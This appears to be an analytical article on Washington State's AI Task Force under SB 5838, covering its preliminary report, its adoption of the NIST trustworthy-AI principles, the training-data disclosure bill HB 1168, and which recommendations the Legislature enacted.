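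The Legislature noted in SB 5838 that many businesses and agencies, including WaTech, had already written AI principles, which shared themes such as accountability, transparency and human control. TVW lists the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a 2022 set of protections for people affected by automated systems, as a reference for the subcommittees' October discussion of principles. But the Task Force had only weeks left, and the change to HB 1999 was the only policy recommendation it voted on that year.

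### Trustworthy AI and transparency

The staff say the principles should promote trustworthy AI, meaning AI that is "transparent, reliable, ethical, and aligned with human values". They expect principles to help governments and organizations write rules that reduce harm and respect fundamental rights.

This description is too general to decide a real case. A bank that wanted to know whether its lending model was trustworthy would find no test of reliability and no explanation of whose values count. The Legislature had asked for a definition of ethical AI, but the staff use the word "ethical" without explaining it.

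The staff put transparency first because they think the rest of AI policy depends on it. They argue that policymakers can't increase AI's benefits or limit its harms without knowing how companies develop AI systems and when they use them. That is reasonable, but the staff claim too much when they write that transparent systems are "understandable, manageable, and accountable". Even if a developer published every source of its training data, it might still be impossible to explain why its model rejected a particular job applicant. Even an applicant who got an explanation would need a law or a regulator to hold anyone responsible.

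### The 17 subjects in SB 5838

The guiding principles are easy to confuse with another item in SB 5838, a set of proposed state guidelines for developing and using AI. The law itself lists five aims for those guidelines:

- keep appropriate human agency and oversight
- have high-risk systems pass internal and external security testing before public release
- protect data privacy and security
- give consumers appropriate transparency when they deal with AI or its products
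- ensure accountability, with attention to oversight, impact assessments and audits

The Legislature chose these aims in March 2024, and the preliminary report reprints them. They are not principles proposed by the Task Force, which had not yet written the guidelines.

The table below compares the report with all 17 subjects. "Described only" means that the staff give some of the information the law calls for but make no recommendation. "Postponed" means that the law calls for recommendations, principles or guidelines and the Task Force had none yet, even if the staff discuss the problem.

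| Subject | Grade | What the report contains |
|---|---|---|
| Literature review of policy issues | Described only | Short background chapter |
| Existing legal protections | Described only | Survey of AI laws and policies |
| Guiding principles, definition of ethical AI | Postponed | Plan for 2025 |
| High-risk uses | Described only | Examples such as hiring and credit |
| Grants and incentives for innovation | Described only | Other states' programs |
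| Appropriate uses and limits | Postponed | Other governments' rules |
| Use of training data | Postponed | Privacy and copyright concerns |
| Algorithmic discrimination | Described only | Facial recognition, lending |
| Reducing biased outputs | Postponed | Plan for 2025 |
| Transparency | Postponed | Reasons for putting it first |
| Racial equity | Described only | Facial recognition, redlining |
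| Civil liberties | Described only | Brief mentions, mainly of privacy |
| Educating the public | Postponed | Voter guide, but no advice to the state |
| Voice and likeness, AI in employment decisions | Described only | Deepfakes, hiring tools |
| State guidelines | Postponed | The law's five aims |
| Civil and criminal remedies | Recommendation made | The change to HB 1999 |
| Ongoing committee on emerging technology | Postponed | The law's wording only |

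The Task Force made a recommendation on one subject, while the staff described eight subjects and left another eight for later. The recommendation covers only part of its subject, because the law asks for a review of civil and criminal remedies in general and the members addressed only one group of offenses. However, SB 5838 allowed the Task Force to leave subjects for later reports.

### The plans for 2025

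The staff set out a work plan for each of the eight subcommittees. Seven of the plans led to at least one recommendation in the *Washington State Artificial Intelligence Task Force Interim Report* (2025).

| Subcommittee | Plan for 2025 | Result in the interim report |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical AI and Governance | Guiding principles, a definition of ethical AI, a structure for applying them | NIST principles; risk-management rules for high-risk AI |
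| Consumer Protection and Privacy | Transparency, algorithmic discrimination | Disclosure of training data |
| Public Safety | High-risk uses, AI in law enforcement | Disclosure of AI use by police |
| Health Care and Accessibility | Patient care, public health benefits, insurance eligibility | Limits on AI when insurers decide whether to approve care in advance |
| Education and Workforce | AI in schools and colleges, effects on the workforce | More investment in science, technology and AI education |
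| Industry and Innovation/Climate and Energy | Grants and incentives, energy demand | Grant program for small businesses |
| Government Efficiency/State Security and Cybersecurity | Agencies' purchase and use of AI, staff training, cybersecurity | None |
| Labor and Employment/Transportation | Job losses, job quality, worker protections | Advisory group on AI in the workplace |

The ethics and consumer protection subcommittees worked together on their three recommendations. The government subcommittee was still preparing guidelines on how agencies should buy and use AI and meant to finish them for the final report. The Task Force never adopted these guidelines as a recommendation, and it also made no recommendation on energy.

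None of the plans mentions an ongoing committee, civil and criminal remedies, or protection for people's voices and likenesses, although the staff promise in general terms that the subcommittees will cover what the law requires.

The work also started late. The staff announced a full Task Force meeting for January 2025 and expected recommendations throughout the year. The Washington State Attorney General's Office lists no full meeting between December 16, 2024, and July 18, 2025, although subcommittees met in the meantime. The first votes came on August 21, after the 2025 legislative session had ended, so legislators considered that year's AI bills without any of the expected recommendations.

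### The NIST principles

At the August 21 meeting the Task Force voted 13 to 1, with one abstention and four members absent, to borrow its principles from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency. In January 2023, NIST had published its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary method for finding and reducing risks over the life of an AI system. The framework lists seven characteristics of trustworthy AI, which the Task Force asked the Legislature to adopt as guiding principles for AI policy:

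- Valid and reliable: the system does what its intended use requires, and does so consistently.
- Safe: it doesn't harm people's lives or health, property or the environment.
- Secure and resilient: it keeps out unauthorized users and recovers quickly from attacks and outages.
- Accountable and transparent: someone has clear responsibility for it, and people can get information suited to their role.
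- Explainable and interpretable: people can learn how it works and what its output means.
- Privacy-enhanced: it protects personal data, for example by using less of it.
- Fair, with harmful bias managed: its developers and users look for discrimination and deal with it.

The Task Force added an eighth principle for government agencies, from WaTech, that AI should serve a public purpose by helping the state deliver better and more equitable services.

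The members chose the NIST list partly because many others already used it or something similar. They cite IBM, Microsoft, the State of California and WaTech, and point to similar principles from the EU and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development. WaTech had announced in August 2023, seven months before SB 5838 became law, that the state intended to follow the NIST principles, so the Task Force could have recommended them in its first report. Waiting allowed more public comment, since the staff sent draft recommendations to more than 300 people, but the members ended up endorsing a standard that the state's own IT agency had followed for two years.

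The recommendation only partly meets the requirement in SB 5838. The Task Force calls the list "Ethical AI Principles" but never separately defines ethical AI. The seven principles also don't include human oversight, the first of the law's aims for state guidelines, although the Task Force mentions oversight under accountability.

According to Christine Brewer's *Washington State AI Task Force Final Report* (2026), no legislator had introduced a bill to adopt the principles by August 2026. Brewer lobbies for PIA Washington, an association of insurance agents, and her account is a status list for its members. The lack of a bill may matter little in practice, because the principles were meant to guide policymakers and would not have bound companies. A separate recommendation would have had more force by requiring developers and users of high-risk AI to follow a recognized framework, such as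 NIST's, and publish how they manage risks. Brewer lists two related bills, HB 2157 and SB 6284, neither of which passed.

### Training data and HB 1168

The Task Force's other priority was transparency. Representative Clyde Shavers, a Task Force member, introduced a transparency bill, HB 1168, on January 13, 2025, two weeks after the preliminary report came out and before the members had agreed on what to recommend. It would have required developers of generative AI to publish where their training data came from, whether they had bought or licensed it, whether it included personal information, and whether they had modified it. The Attorney General would have enforced the law, with a $5,000 penalty for developers who failed to publish.

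The bill closely followed California's AB 2013 and had the support of the Transparency Coalition, which campaigns for disclosure laws. Stang's *Washington lawmakers weigh new artificial intelligence regulations* reports that at a January hearing the group's co-founder, Jai Jaisimha, held up a pack of gum and told legislators that people know more about its ingredients than about AI models. It also reports that the Association of Washington Business and the Washington Technology Industry Association (WTIA) opposed the bill. Rose Feliciano of TechNet objected that it didn't protect trade secrets, and Robert Singleton of the Chamber of Progress, another technology group, warned of "spurious lawsuits" without taking a position on the bill.

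The Washington State Legislature's *House Bill Report HB 1168* (2025) records that the House technology committee approved a revised version on January 28. The Appropriations Committee heard the bill on February 25 but never voted on it. The Transparency Coalition's *Tech lobby and a tight budget end bid for Washington State AI* (2025) blames the bill's failure on technology lobbyists and competition for money in a tight budget year. The group had campaigned for the bill, so it had reason to blame its opponents, but Stang's reporting confirms that the industry resisted it. BillTrack50 (2025) lists the bill's last action on January 12, 2026, when it was back in committee.

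The Task Force discussed HB 1168 after the 2025 session, and on September 25 it voted 14 to 1, with two abstentions, to recommend a disclosure law. Its version adds a requirement that developers explain how they check data for bias and handle sensitive personal information. But it exempts trade secrets, which answers Feliciano's objection. The Transparency Coalition welcomes this kind of scrutiny in *Washington State AI Task Force works on getting transparency and disclosure right* (2025), because hard questions from people with experience can improve a bill.

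Shavers tried again in January 2026 with the Washington State Legislature's *House Bill 2503* (2026), which would have required only a high-level summary of the training data, starting in 2027. BillTrack50 (2026) shows it still in committee on January 30. He had more success with HB 1170, on detecting AI-generated content, which became law in 2026. It also concerns transparency, but Brewer notes the Task Force hadn't recommended it.

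### Eleven recommendations, four enacted

The Task Force made 11 recommendations in its three reports: one in 2024, eight in 2025 and two in 2026. The Washington State Attorney General's Office (2026) counts eight that legislators addressed in bills, and four that the Legislature enacted in whole or in part:

- SB 5105, on fabricated depictions of minors
- SB 5395, under which AI can't be the sole basis for denying care
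- SB 6002, on disclosure of AI use by police, which covers only license plate readers
- HB 2225, on companion chatbots, which simulate a personal relationship with the user

These totals make the Task Force look more influential than it was. The Legislature had already passed the chatbot bill when the members voted for their chatbot recommendation on April 24, 2026, though they had announced the subject in the interim report. Of the eight recommendations with bills, the one on workplace guidelines had no bill of its own, and legislators rejected it as an amendment to HB 1833. HB 1833, which would have created the grant program, passed the House but died in a Senate committee. The recommendations without a bill were the NIST principles, investment in education, and the permanent advisory body, a recommendation the members had only just adopted.

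### Reactions to the preliminary report

Summit Law Group wrote the most detailed outside review and found mostly familiar information, one recommendation and "many lingering questions" in the report. Its lawyers had expected this from a first report. They called the recommendation simple, practical and effective, but didn't discuss whether it was constitutional.

The lawyers also asked whether the Task Force would move on to broader proposals, and whether it would develop its own approach or adopt an existing one. The interim report made eight recommendations on a wide range of subjects and adopted a set of principles from NIST. The lawyers also wanted to know what the business advisory group would contribute and whether the Task Force would hear from vulnerable groups. Tribes, which had no seat on the Task Force, raised concerns through their advisory group in 2025, especially about keeping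 control of Tribal data.

The Transparency Coalition read the report very differently. In *Washington State AI Task Force raises AI transparency, accountability as priorities*, the group said the report contained "strong recommendations" to require transparency and accountability in AI development. The headline is accurate in calling transparency a priority, but the text doesn't support the claim about recommendations. The passages the group quotes about transparency and trustworthy AI come from the chapter on plans for 2025, where the staff write that the Task Force "will examine policy recommendations" on the subject. The members had not voted on any such recommendation.

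The group stood to benefit from the stronger reading. It was already helping legislators write disclosure bills, which it presented as a response to the Task Force's call, and it said it had worked to get transparency and training data into SB 5838. The group did anticipate the Task Force's direction, since Task Force members endorsed a disclosure law nine months later.

In February 2025 John Stang briefly covered the report for the public broadcaster Cascade PBS, in an article on that session's AI bills. He correctly reported a single recommendation, but dated HB 1999 to 2023 instead of 2024 and mistakenly listed tribes among the Task Force's members. The wrong date may come from the report itself, whose summary calls HB 1999 a law "enacted last year" even though the cover is dated December 2024. He may have listed tribes as members because of the Tribal Advisory Group.

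UW Law published a favorable article about the students who helped with the research. The article is a useful account of how they worked, but the school was praising its own project.

There seems to have been little other coverage. The Seattle Times, GeekWire, the Washington State Standard and The Center Square don't appear to have published stories about the report when it came out, although The Center Square had covered the Task Force's first meeting. GeekWire (2025) wrote at length about the interim report a year later and mentioned the preliminary report only in passing. Reporters had little reason to cover a report that was released two days before New Year's and made one recommendation, on a subject legislators were already working on.

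Business, labor and civil liberties groups don't seem to have responded publicly to the report either. The Association of Washington Business and the WTIA objected to HB 1168, not to the report. Several of the groups most likely to comment, including the WTIA, the Washington State Labor Council and ACLU-Washington, had representatives on the Task Force and could raise their concerns there. Under the bylaws, members could not speak for the Task Force on their own and were to keep the Attorney General's staff informed of media interviews, but they could still speak for their own organizations.
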